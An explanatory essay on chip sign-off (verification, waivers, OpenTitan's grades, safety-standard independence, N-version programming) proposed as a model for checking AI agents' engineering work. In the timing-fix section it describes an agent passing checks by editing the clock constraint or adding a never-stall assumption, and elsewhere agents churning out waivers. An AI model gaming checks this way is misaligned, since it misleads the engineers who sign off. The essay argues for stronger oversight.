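# Chip sign-off as a model for overseeing engineering work produced by AI

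## How a chip is signed off, and why AI-made designs raise the question

Chip sign-off is the set of checks and approvals that a design must pass before its owners release it to the next stage of work or to manufacture. Software runs most of the checks, such as proving that two descriptions of a circuit behave alike. People decide what to check, which failures to accept, and whether to release the design. This arrangement exists because nobody can read all of a modern chip, which has billions of transistors. People who must accept work from AI agents (language models that plan a task, run software tools and revise their output from the results) now face a similar problem, because agents write chip designs, compilers and other large artifacts faster than people can read them. Chip sign-off is therefore a candidate model for overseeing the agents' work.

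### One block, from specification to silicon

Suppose a chip needs a small queue between two of its parts. The specification, a paragraph of English, requires a block that stores up to eight 32-bit words, returns them in the order they arrived, and accepts no new word when full.

A designer turns this into RTL (register-transfer-level code), which describes what the circuit does on each clock cycle. A second engineer tests the RTL in simulation. That engineer writes a testbench, code that feeds inputs to the simulated queue and checks its outputs, and a golden model, a reference whose behavior the team takes as correct. For a queue, the golden model can be a few lines of Python that add words to one end of a list and remove them from the other. The scoreboard is the part of the testbench that compares the queue's outputs with the golden model's. Whenever the designer changes the RTL, the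 team reruns the full set of tests, called the regression.

The queue stores 256 bits, so its contents alone can take 2^256 values, about 10^77, and simulation can test only a tiny fraction of them. Engineers therefore use coverage to judge whether they have run enough tests. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that the tests have exercised. Functional coverage is the share of a hand-written list of behaviors that the tests have reached. For the queue, that list would include filling it, emptying it and trying to write to it when full. Coverage doesn't measure whether the queue behaved correctly during those tests, so the scoreboard checks that separately.

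The team can prove some things about the design. An assertion is a machine-checkable statement of something the design must always or never do, such as "the queue never holds more than eight words". Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the design satisfies an assertion under stated assumptions. The proof covers every sequence of inputs the assumptions allow, which simulation cannot do, but the team can prove only the assertions that someone thought to write down.

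Synthesis software next converts the RTL into a netlist, the list of gates and wires that will implement it. No person could compare the two by eye on a large design, so another program runs equivalence checking, a proof that two versions of a design behave the same. This check doesn't catch a mistake already in the RTL, because the netlist reproduces it.

Placement and routing software then arranges the gates and draws the wires, and the result is a GDSII file, the layout that goes to the factory. From here the checks are mostly physical. Static timing analysis adds up the delays along each path from one storage element to the next. With a one-gigahertz clock a signal has 1,000 picoseconds to arrive, so each path must satisfy

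launch delay + gate delays + wire delays + setup time ≤ 1,000 ps

where the setup time is how long the signal must hold steady before the next clock edge. A path with 60 + 700 + 150 + 40 = 950 picoseconds passes with 50 to spare. Design-rule checking compares the drawn shapes with the factory's limits on widths and spacings. Layout-versus-schematic checking runs backwards, extracting a circuit from the shapes and comparing it with the netlist. Further analyses look for supply voltage that sags when many gates switch together, and for wires that will wear out early.

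A check may flag a shape that the factory has agreed to accept, or an item on the coverage list may turn out to be unreachable. In each such case, someone writes a waiver, which records the decision to accept a failed or skipped check. The people responsible review the results and the waivers and approve the tape-out, the release of the finished layout to the factory. When the chips come back, engineers power them up in a laboratory and run real workloads on them. A bug that got past the checks meant to catch it is called an escape, and a serious enough one forces a respin, another round of manufacturing.

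The queue's specification doesn't cover the case where the sender writes and the receiver reads in the same clock cycle while the queue is full. The queue could accept the new word, since a slot is opening up, or refuse it. Suppose the designer chose "refuse" and the engineer who wrote the golden model happened to choose the same, but the team building the sender assumed "accept". Every check on the queue will pass, and unless a test of the queue and sender together hits that exact cycle, the finished chip will occasionally lose a word.

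### Why chipmaking checks before release

In most software, a bug that loses a word of data can be fixed with a patch, but changing a chip's circuit requires new masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print the chip layer by layer. According to Hertz (2026), in *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows*, fixing a flawed block that has reached silicon costs a mask set. The team also loses the months it takes to manufacture and test the chip again. The bug is also harder to find by then, because an engineer can look at any signal on any cycle in simulation, but in silicon can see little beyond what reaches the pins and what any built-in debug circuitry exposes. Another difficulty is that the factory is often a different company from the designer and builds what the file describes without knowing what the circuit is for.

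So the industry spends its effort early. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey by the toolmaker Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group, found that verification takes roughly half of project time. Even so, only 5% of the chip teams that responded reached production without a respin, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

Engineers signed for chip designs before any of this software existed. In the late 1960s, engineers at firms such as Intel drew their circuits by hand, and a skilled draftsman transferred the drawings to large sheets of vellum to make the layout for the masks. The engineer then checked the vellum by hand and signed it. Each later edit got a note, another check and another signature. One person could do all this because the drawings were small and because that person already knew what the circuit was meant to do.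 By signing, the engineer confirmed both that the copy was faithful and that the design was sensible. In the modern flow, programs check the copying, while judging whether the design is sensible depends on a golden model, a coverage list, a set of assertions and the people who wrote them.

### What AI does in chip design now

Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of 604 survey participants used AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification flow. The survey counted established machine-learning and optimization methods as AI, so the first figure may well include teams that tune their regression tests with an old statistical technique. The second figure is more telling, and a company selling AI tools would have little reason to understate it. The leading uses were debugging, generating testbenches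 and tests, and analyzing coverage, so AI is being used to check designs as well as to make them. Respondents named integration with existing tools, data quality, and trust as the main obstacles; cost was not among them.

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens are introducing products that go much further. They are the three leading vendors of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use for every step described above. At the Computex trade show in June, Cadence (2026) announced a version of its ChipStack agent that it bills as the first fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design. The agent works from the specification through RTL, verification planning, simulation and formal analysis to debugging. Cadence claims that the agent validates RTL more than 40 times faster and cuts a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day. Synopsys (2026) followed in July with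 an agent that runs verification from the test plan to the coverage target. Synopsys claims that its agent reaches validated RTL "up to 50X" faster, with 20% more coverage.

These are the vendors' own numbers, and little evidence supports them yet. Synopsys compares its agent with "traditional" workflows that lack its agent technology, and names neither the design it measured nor the kind of coverage that rose. When the two companies made their announcements, Cadence was promising early access in the second half of 2026, and Synopsys customers were still evaluating its technology. Downing (2026) reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys has since presented Autopilot, a platform with seven specialized agents, and plans to make it generally available by the end of the year. In *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design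 Autonomous at DAC*, Burke (2026) is enthusiastic about the whole development, and works for a firm that advises technology companies, but still lists named customers and audited baselines for the 50-fold claim among the things to watch for.

Autonomy labels are not much help either. Cadence describes its agent as having "Level-5 autonomy". *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale that starts with manual layout at level 0 and stops at level 4, where a system takes a design from RTL to GDSII with no human intervention. The paper reported that, at the end of 2025, no agent built on a language model had yet demonstrated a complete tape-out of an industrial-grade chip at level 4.

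The agents' work is all checked by older tools, according to Downing (2026) in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*. Cadence's agent calls the company's existing Xcelium simulator and Jasper formal prover. In July Siemens (2026) announced that its Fuse agents would continuously test their decisions against deterministic, physics-based engines, in a product range that includes Calibre, its software for sign-off checks on the layout. Zang and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a language model makes proposals, the compiler, timing analyzer and rule checker accept or reject them, and the error log from a rejection is used in the next attempt. According to Hertz, this is done because training pushes a language model toward plausible output, with correctness as a byproduct. A sign-off tool analyzes an existing design and returns the same answer every time for the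 same design.

That is a good defense, but a tool that returns the same answer every time will also repeat a wrong answer if someone gives it bad data. Timing analysis looks up its delays in Liberty files, tables of how each kind of gate performs at different voltages and temperatures. Hertz points out that a bad entry is invisible, and that the timing tool can pass a chip that will be too slow once it is made. Siemens is now giving agents the job of generating and verifying Liberty files, which they do by running the company's characterization software. Agents would then produce the data that the check relies on as well as the designs it checks.

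These workflows still formally include people. The toolkit that Siemens (2026) released to early users in February has five agents, which write RTL, check it for coding errors, check signals that pass between parts of the chip running on different clocks, draft verification plans, and debug. Engineers review the RTL and approve the verification plan step by step. Two of the agents also offer the engineer automated "fixes or waivers". A fix changes the design so that it passes the check, while a waiver accepts the failure without changing the design, so whoever approves a waiver needs to understand why the check failed.

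*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 agent systems available by the end of August 2026. One dates from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. The survey examines each system's handoffs, the points where a producer passes something to a consumer for the next engineering step. It states this rule: "Producer-side success alone does not establish consumer acceptance." The consumer, usually another tool, accepts the work only when it meets the consumer's own requirements on interface, meaning, configuration and version.

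In the survey's main example, an agent optimizes a netlist and passes it to physical design, which rejects it if equivalence checking fails. Even a good netlist can cause problems if it comes with outdated timing constraints or the wrong version of a library. The evidence must also come from checks on the exact netlist delivered, since a clean report on an earlier version doesn't show that the current one is acceptable.

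Results collected by Liu and colleagues show that an agent's work can pass a check more often than it is correct. MEIC, an agent system that repairs faulty RTL, gets 93% of its cases through the syntax check but fixes the behavior in only 78%. CorrectBench writes testbenches from a specification and validates them itself. The validation step succeeds 88.85% of the time, but only 70.13% of the testbenches it finally delivers pass. Someone who relied on the agent's own check would accept a good deal of faulty work, which testers call false acceptance.

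Missing references are a deeper worry. Of the 115 systems, 63 start from human material such as a written specification. Of those 63, 52 report results from some checker, but only two take in an explicit reference from outside, such as a golden model. Liu and colleagues warn that when one model interprets the specification and then produces both the design and the material for checking it, the two can agree and both be wrong. In the queue example, it took a coincidence for two engineers to make the same guess about a write to a full queue. An agent that writes both the RTL and the golden model would likely make the same guess in both.

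Much of sign-off has never depended on a human having made the design. Programs have been turning RTL into netlists since the 1980s, and equivalence checking, timing analysis and layout rules apply to an agent's files just as they do to a person's. Other parts depend on people in ways that nobody had to spell out. A second engineer reads the specification independently, the list of behaviors to cover reflects long experience with human designers' mistakes, and whoever signs can ask the designer what a strange piece of code is for. AI-made designs therefore raise the question of which parts of sign-off depend on the designer being human.

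## Writing the acceptance criteria and naming who signs

The engineers who disagreed about writing to a full queue could have settled it by talking for a minute. An agent that meets the same gap in a specification can pick an answer and carry on, and the person who later accepts the queue may never learn there was a choice. A team that hands work to agents therefore has to put more in writing before the work starts.

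It has to settle what the design must do, what the team assumes about the design's surroundings, what evidence must exist before anyone accepts it, and who does the accepting. An acceptance contract is a fixed statement of all this. For the queue, a short one might look like this:

- R1: The queue returns words in the order they arrived.
- R2: The queue never holds more than eight words.
- R3: A full queue refuses a new word, even if the receiver reads one in the same cycle.
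- A1: The sender holds a refused word steady until the queue accepts it.
- E1: Acceptance requires formal proofs of R2 and R3 under A1, and a passing regression against the golden model for R1.
- U1: The lead of the sender's team approves R3 and A1. The verification lead approves everything else.

Because the lines are numbered, every later test, proof and waiver can refer to a particular one. The sender's team has to approve R3, so the two teams discover their disagreement before anyone writes RTL.

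Vague requirements are harder to spot than missing ones. Sreekaladevi, Gadde and colleagues, in *AI-Powered Hardware Verification*, give an example from the chipmaker Infineon: "The ASIC shall provide for a rapid startup." (An ASIC is a chip designed for one use.) Nobody can test that until someone decides how fast the startup must be. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, makes the same complaint about "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer per cycle in steady traffic, an average rate under bursts, or a limit on delay when the receiver is busy.

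Language models can help write acceptance criteria, within limits. Infineon had one review more than 1,500 product requirements against a style guide, and one team reported that its comments matched the human experts' for over half of the requirements tested. But a clear, unambiguous requirement can still be wrong. Listing everything to check is even harder. *SIGMA*, by Krushnan, Goud and colleagues, describes a trial at Cadence in which three models extracted verification plans from the specification of one small communications block. The work took three days instead of about two weeks. But by the team's own scoring, the best plan was 80% complete and the worst 65%, so someone still had to find what was missing.

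### OpenTitan's stages and thresholds

OpenTitan is a useful model because it publishes its sign-off rules. It is an open-source design for a root of trust, a security chip that a device relies on to confirm that the code it runs is authorized. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip was shipping in Chromebooks, after seven years of work.

OpenTitan grades each block of the chip separately for design and verification. The design grades run from D0, when the RTL doesn't work yet, to D3, when the design is complete. The verification grades run from V0 to V3, and two extra grades, D2S and V2S, cover defenses against attack. A third scale has three steps: specification, development and signed off.

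Much of the acceptance contract takes shape at D1 and V1. According to OpenTitan's *Signoff Checklist*, the specification must be 90% complete at D1, with every feature defined. To reach V1 the team needs a complete test plan in which each planned test maps to a design feature. The reviewers of that plan include, where applicable, the block's designer, one or two other verification engineers, a software engineer, the chip's architect, its verification lead and a security architect. The later grades have numerical thresholds:

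| Evidence | V2, "Testing Complete" | V3, "Verification Complete" |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly regression, with varied random inputs | 90% passing | 100% passing, for at least a week |
| Code coverage | 90% | 100%, with waivers |
| Functional coverage | 90% | 100%, with waivers |
| Assertions proved, where the team uses formal verification | 90% | 100% |
| Share of the logic that can affect at least one assertion | 75% | 100% |
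| Bugs | High-priority bugs fixed, causes of the rest known | All fixed |

An older copy of the checklist sets functional coverage at V2 to 70%, so a reader needs to know which version a team followed.

In OpenTitan, the maintainer of a block nominates it for the next design or verification grade by editing a text file and submitting the change for review, and other engineers can object. A Technical Committee handles full sign-off. The reviewers reread the specification, the RTL and the test plan, and confirm that the team has completed or waived every code coverage item. A software representative signs separately for the low-level software interface. The project must also record the exact version of the files it signed off. OpenTitan describes a signed-off block as one that "should be bug free", but if someone finds a bug afterwards, the block returns to development and has to go through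 sign-off again.

Practice looks looser than the rules. OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions* requires every block to reach D3 and V3, and then full sign-off, before the final release of a design. Yet the project's status page, *Hardware*, shows only three signed-off entries among the shared blocks and those specific to Earl Grey, the design described in Google's announcement. All three are early versions with later successors, and most of the mature entries are at V2S. Google reported coverage "above 90%" for Earl Grey and its blocks, and 90% is the V2 threshold.

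An outsider can't tell what the team accepted in place of V3, or why, because the final tape-out checklist is confidential by default. The team may not have skipped any required work, since project leads can modify the milestone template, the status page may lag behind the work, and V3 permits waivers.

### Wang's acceptance contract

OpenTitan's procedure relies on colleagues reading each other's changes and objecting. Wang, an independent researcher, published a proposal in November 2026 for changes that come from AI agents, with more of the rules in a form that software can enforce. It starts from a contract with five parts:

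Γ = (R, A, P, M, U)

In the contract, R is the list of requirements and A is the list of assumptions about the environment. P holds the constraints on implementation, such as the clock speed. M specifies what evidence is mandatory, including which methods count, and U lists who may approve what. The contract stays fixed while the agent works on a change. Anyone who wants to alter it has to create a new version and get it approved separately.

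Each piece of evidence becomes a record that names the requirement it supports, the exact files and configuration checked, the method and its settings, the assumptions, the scope, the outcome, and the tool and authority that produced it, with a link to the logs. Scope matters because two apparent passes can mean very different things. Suppose a formal tool examines the queue's first eight cycles after a reset and finds no overflow. Overflowing the queue takes nine writes, so even a badly broken queue would pass. Recording the scope shows that the check was bounded and therefore doesn't satisfy a contract that requires a full proof.

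Wang then applies three tests to every record:

- A record is valid if its method, outcome, scope and authority satisfy the requirement in question.
- It is fresh if everything it depends on still matches the version under review, or if someone with authority has approved an argument that the change doesn't affect it.
- It is authentic if reviewers can trace it to an authorized run of the tool.

An authentic report on last week's design may be stale. A simulation run this morning can be both authentic and fresh but still fail the validity test if the contract requires a proof.

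A gate combines the tests. It accepts a change only if

Protected ∧ Approvals ∧ (for every item in M, some record is Valid ∧ Fresh ∧ Authentic)

where "Protected" means that nobody has altered the contract during the work. The agent may read the error messages and suggest changes to the contract. It can't approve those changes, and it has no write access to the official checks, the sign-off constraints or the recorded outcomes. Whether the people and tools behind the gate are independent of the agent in other ways is a separate problem.

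Wang's scheme decides which evidence is fresh by keeping a graph of the files, settings and assumptions that each piece of evidence depends on. When one of those changes, everything downstream of it becomes stale. This is safe only if the graph contains every dependency that matters, and Wang concedes that the file-level dependencies in ordinary build systems rarely capture enough. If the team is unsure whether evidence is still fresh, it reruns the check.

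Wang has tested the scheme only on synthetic records. A small Python program generates design versions, contracts and results, then confirms that a stale result can't satisfy a new version, a bounded check can't pass as a full proof, and editing a protected constraint causes a rejection. These tests support the bookkeeping logic, but they provide no evidence that engineers could keep a complete dependency graph for a real chip or that the gate would catch more bugs than current practice.

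Wang also addresses the objection that this is just good continuous integration, the common practice of rebuilding and testing a project after every change. Wang replies that much of it should be, and points to OpenTitan as a public example. OpenTitan requires an exact version identifier at final sign-off, but individual lines of its checklists often just read "Done", without identifying the version that somebody checked. Wang's approach differs by recording that version for each item, though under Wang's cost model this bookkeeping may cost more than it saves on a small block.

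### A timing fix that loses data

Wang illustrates the scheme with a buffer that passes a stream of words from a producer to a consumer. The producer raises a "valid" signal when it has a word to send, and the receiving side raises "ready" when it can take one. A word moves at a clock edge when both signals are up. In the existing design, the ready signal travels back to the producer through a long chain of gates within one clock cycle. Suppose the trip takes 1,080 picoseconds but the clock allows only 1,000.

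An engineer asks an agent to fix the timing. The contract allows extra delay before each word comes out, up to a limit. It still requires one word per cycle when neither side is stalling, and it forbids changes to the clock speed or the interface.

The agent might simply store the ready signal in a register, which splits the long path into two short ones. The timing problem disappears, but the producer now learns one cycle late that the consumer has stopped. Say the buffer has room for one word:

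1. In the first cycle the consumer is ready. Word A leaves the buffer and word B enters.
2. In the second cycle the consumer stops, so B has to stay where it is. The producer still sees "ready" from the cycle before and sends word C.
3. The buffer has nowhere to put C, and the word is lost.

A correct fix adds a second storage slot to catch C. The old regression may well pass with or without the fix, because a test in which the consumer is always ready never reaches step 2. If the agent also wrote the reference model from the same misunderstanding, the model may lose the same word, and the scoreboard will report a match.

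The right test compares the words that the old and new buffers deliver between one reset and the next, in order, and ignores the exact cycle. A stricter test that compares the buffers on every cycle would reject a correct fix, because the contract allows words to come out later than before. The test has to compare the words' contents too, since counting them would miss a corrupted word. If the contract requires every word to eventually arrive, it must also include the assumption that the consumer keeps taking words, because no design can meet that requirement if the consumer stops forever.

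Changing the buffer also makes much of the old evidence out of date, so the team has to repeat the simulations, the proofs about the buffer and the synthesis checks. The old timing report describes a layout that no longer exists, and the team needs a new one even if the new RTL passes simulation. A proof about a separate decoder elsewhere on the chip can remain valid if none of its settings or assumptions have changed. But if the extra storage shifts the placement of gates across the chip, the team may have to rerun every physical check.

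An agent that can edit the timing constraints has an easier way to get a passing timing report. It could change the clock period from 1,000 to 1,100 picoseconds, and the 1,080-picosecond path would pass with 20 picoseconds to spare, but the chip would run at about 909 megahertz instead of 1,000. The agent could also make a failing proof succeed by assuming that the consumer never stalls. Both edits change what the team agreed to accept without changing the design. A slower clock may be reasonable for the product, but the person with authority over the clock speed should make that choice, in a new version of the contract. The agent's edit would fail the "Protected" condition of Wang's gate even though the timing report passed.

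### Waivers

Projects rarely satisfy every line of a contract, so they need a way to accept exceptions, or waivers. In OpenTitan's design checks, higher grades require approval from a higher authority. At D2, somebody must review the waivers for lint, an automatic search for suspicious code. By D3, the technical steering committee must sign off on those waivers and on any for signals that cross between parts of the chip running on different clocks.

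A good waiver records which check failed, on which version, why the failure is acceptable, who agreed, and when someone should look again. Published waivers usually record less. OpenTitan's *OTBN Checklist*, for a block that runs cryptographic code, waives one document with the explanation "This checklist item has been added retrospectively." It also waives setting up the clock-crossing check because no tool flow existed for single blocks, and defers the matter to the sign-off of the whole chip. Every V2 item on the page is marked "Not Started", while every V2S item, which should come later, is marked "Done". Someone may have forgotten to update the page, but a person deciding whether to sign couldn't tell from the page alone.

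Counting the waivers in OpenTitan's *ENTROPY_SRC Checklist* requires reading the notes as well as the status column. Two lines are marked "Waived", but three marked "Done" also have exceptions in their notes: one interface was only partly tested, some code coverage on that interface was waived, and the review of standard test categories left out security, power and debugging. The later security lines are marked "Done", so the team seems to have returned to security.

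Schedule pressure gives teams a reason to grant more waivers near the end of a project. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which 75% of chip projects ran late. Under OpenTitan's milestone definitions, design changes after the last planned round of fixes delay the tape-out, while a waiver takes only a line of text. Deferred checks add to the pressure. Both of the blocks above leave their clock-crossing checks to the whole-chip team, which has to complete them by the time the RTL is frozen, along with any checks other blocks have deferred. None of these documents includes waiver counts over time, so the only evidence that waivers increase late in a project is these incentives and a few examples.

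When OpenTitan added a review of security testing to its checklist, Iyer noted in *Update V2S checklists* that the review itself "can be waived for most blocks". Old waivers also go out of date, as old test results do. A team may exclude code from its coverage figures because no normal input can reach it, but a security test that deliberately injects faults may reach it. OpenTitan therefore requires teams to regenerate and review such exclusions once the security tests exist.

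Agents make waivers easy to write. Siemens' tools already offer engineers automated fixes or waivers, and an agent told to produce a clean report could quickly write 300 plausible justifications, each of which would take the approver longer to check than it took to generate. It seems wise to let agents draft waivers but never grant them, and to put the number of waivers next to every headline result, because "100% with waivers" could mean that the tests reached 998 of 1,000 items, or 700.

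### Who answers for the chip

Amit Chaurasiya, who manages verification at Qualcomm, described a "sign off paradox" in an interview for Electronics For You's *Why AI Cannot Take the Blame for a $100 Million Chip Failure*. AI does more and more of the work, such as writing scripts, managing regressions and changing large amounts of code, but the engineer who approved the design still answers for a failure. Chaurasiya compared this to a car with driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible for an accident, and predicted that "no AI company will ever take responsibility for a silicon failure."

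That is a prediction about contracts, and a vendor could someday sell a warranty. The comparison with driving also overstates how much control the signer has. A driver can see the road and brake, whereas an engineer who approves a chip can't see most of what is in it. If the engineer has no practical way to find the fault, signing mostly determines whom the company blames.

Nobody has read the whole of a large chip for decades, yet signatures have kept some value, partly because organizations divide the job. OpenTitan's security council judges the defenses, its software representatives judge the interface they will have to program, and its steering committee judges waivers. Each signs for something small enough to understand. Signers also claim less than "this chip is correct". Moving a block from V2S to V3 requires 13 checklist items, few enough for a person to examine the evidence for each.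 A signature on them can reasonably mean that this version met these requirements, with these exceptions, and that the signer could have refused.

The value of a sign-off depends on whether somebody competent has read the requirements, the assertions and the waivers, where even small errors matter. In the Cadence trial, the specification called for a state machine to change state one cycle after a certain signal. The AI assistant wrote an assertion that required the change in the same cycle, a difference of a single character, and an engineer corrected it. That error would probably have been found anyway, because a correct design would have failed the assertion and someone would have investigated. But when an assertion is too lenient, the design passes and nobody has a reason to look at the assertion again. For the first block, Krushnan and colleagues had also done the whole verification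 by hand, so they could compare the AI's work with their own. Doing this for the later blocks would have taken too long, so they relied on engineers to review the AI's output.

Electronics For You reports that AI is removing the jobs in which beginners learned verification, even as expert judgment becomes more important. If that continues, companies may find it harder to replace the engineers who can tell a bad assertion from a good one.

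The rate at which agents submit changes may be a more immediate problem. OpenTitan's *Project Governance* requires human review of every change to the code, and the D3 checklist requires a design review by an independent designer. Both rules depend on changes arriving no faster than people can read them. If agents submit changes faster than that, reviewers can let the work pile up, or start approving changes they haven't properly read, in which case the checklist will still be marked "Done".

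## Keeping the checker independent of the maker

A team whose agents submit changes faster than anyone can read them has an obvious next step, which is to give the reading to another agent. How much that helps depends on how independent the second agent is of the first. "Independent" can mean at least four things here:

- Authority: the maker can't overrule the checker or edit its tests.
- Authorship: whoever made the design didn't write the checks.
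- Method: the check reaches its answer by a different route, as a formal proof does when the designer relied on simulation.
- Errors: the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the maker's.

A manager can arrange independence of authority, authorship and method in advance, but someone has to measure whether the maker's and checker's errors are statistically independent. The two engineers who worked on the queue had separate jobs and wrote separate code, probably in different languages, but they made the same guess about how to handle a write to a full queue.

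### What safety standards require

Safety standards deal mostly with authority and authorship. ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades how separate a reviewer must be from the person whose safety work is under review. The website 42how describes four levels in the 2018 edition:

| Level | Who carries out the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | The review is advisable, and a different person should do it if it happens |
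| I1 | A different person |
| I2 | Someone from a different team, who doesn't report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from a different department or organization, with separate management, resources and release authority |

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains that the required independence depends on the ASIL, the standard's grade for the risk a failure would carry.

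Level I3 protects the reviewer from pressure, since a reviewer whose boss also owns the deadline will find it hard to say no. But two people at different companies can meet I3 and still have learned the same wrong rule from the same textbook. AI makes this problem worse, because two departments that look independent on the organization chart can use the same model, one to write a design and the other to review it. It seems safest to count the model as a single author, however many departments use it.

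Aviation has more detailed rules about tools. DO-254, the design-assurance standard for airborne electronics, grades hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E. *AC 20-152A* (2022), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, covers hardware at levels A to C.

Verification Academy's *How Do You Qualify Tools for DO-254* distinguishes assessing a tool from qualifying it, which people often confuse. Assessing a tool means examining its role in the design process and deciding whether it needs qualification. Qualifying it means demonstrating that it produces the expected outputs. A team must assess every tool but needs to qualify only some. According to Cadence, the assessment must go beyond its first step for design tools at levels A, B and C, but for verification tools only at A and B. This makes some sense, because a faulty design tool can put a bug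 into the chip, while a faulty verification tool can only fail to find one.

A team can usually avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output independently. *Tool Qualification Issues for Airborne Electronic Hardware Programmable Logic Devices* (Fischler, Edel and colleagues, 2020), a report for the FAA, describes this as common practice for programmable chips in aircraft. Engineers review what the synthesis and layout tools produce, then test the configured chip. The specialists who approve such work generally accept this, though the report suggests they may do so partly because they know qualification is impractical. Aerospace is a small market, so toolmakers have little reason to produce the necessary documents, and layout tools change with every generation of chips.

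The practice seems to have worked. Fischler and colleagues found quite a few flaws that had entered designs during development, but traced none of them to a malfunction in a properly used design tool. The usual causes included incomplete timing constraints and faulty ready-made blocks.

An AI generator is much harder to qualify than a synthesis tool. A synthesis tool has to preserve the logic it receives, so an engineer can say in advance what a correct output would be. An agent that writes RTL from a paragraph of English has to fill in whatever the paragraph leaves out. Its vendor may also replace the underlying model every few months, and a good record with one version is weak evidence about the next. Engineers therefore have to rely mostly on independent checks of the output.

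Fischler and colleagues point out that a defect survives only if two very unlikely things happen together, with the design process introducing it and verification missing it. If a conventional tool damages one block in 10,000 and the checks miss one damaged block in 100, one block in a million will be faulty. If an AI generator gets one block in 20 wrong, the same checks will leave one block in 2,000 faulty. These figures hold only if the checker's misses are unrelated to the maker's mistakes, which may not be true. Fischler and colleagues note that the best verification tools often come from the vendor of the design tools, so a single misconception can cause an error in the design and also cause the checker to accept it.

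### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers argued about this kind of independence in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is tiny.

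Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, evaluates 15 geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each had a different set of tests so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared all 241 output values with those of a heavily tested reference program.

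Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures had been independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of a computer. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which engineers had already debugged in an earlier experiment. Some parts of a problem are hard, and people working separately make mistakes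 in the same places.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several former students attacked the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as complaining of a "casual programming process", inadequate testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. The critics also said their own UCLA study had found few identical faults.

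The reply is one side of a bitter quarrel, but it is convincing on the main point. The UCLA study ran six programs on 1,000 inputs and never tested whether their failures were statistically independent. Counting identical faults isn't enough to establish independence, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than the Virginia and Irvine students had. A later NASA study, which used 20 programs and 921,000 inputs and had one of the critics on its team, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

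Extra versions still helped, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. In their data, a single program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 4 in 100,000. The improvement was roughly 17-fold, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

Anyone who relied on the theoretical figure for an aircraft would have been badly misled, and testing could not have revealed the error. The target for critical aircraft systems is about one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years of running time. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at such high levels of reliability.

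### Do different models make different mistakes?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of these 48, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

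Most of the failing programs had the same bug. Two of the conditions concern the smallest circle that contains three points, and many agents computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too big. Changing the programming language or the vendor's agent didn't remove the problem. Among pairs of failing programs written in different languages, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) distinguishes how differently programs are written from whether they fail on the same inputs. A team that asks for a second version in Rust will get very different code, but it may fail on exactly the same inputs as the first version.

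Voting still helped, and Ron and colleagues are enthusiastic about it. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of that gain comes from one program whose 10,469 failures were over half of the total, because two better programs can always outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two members shared a bug.

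The same problem arises when one model checks another. Suppose two models sometimes accept false claims, at rates p₁ and p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5% and no correlation, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%, five times as many.

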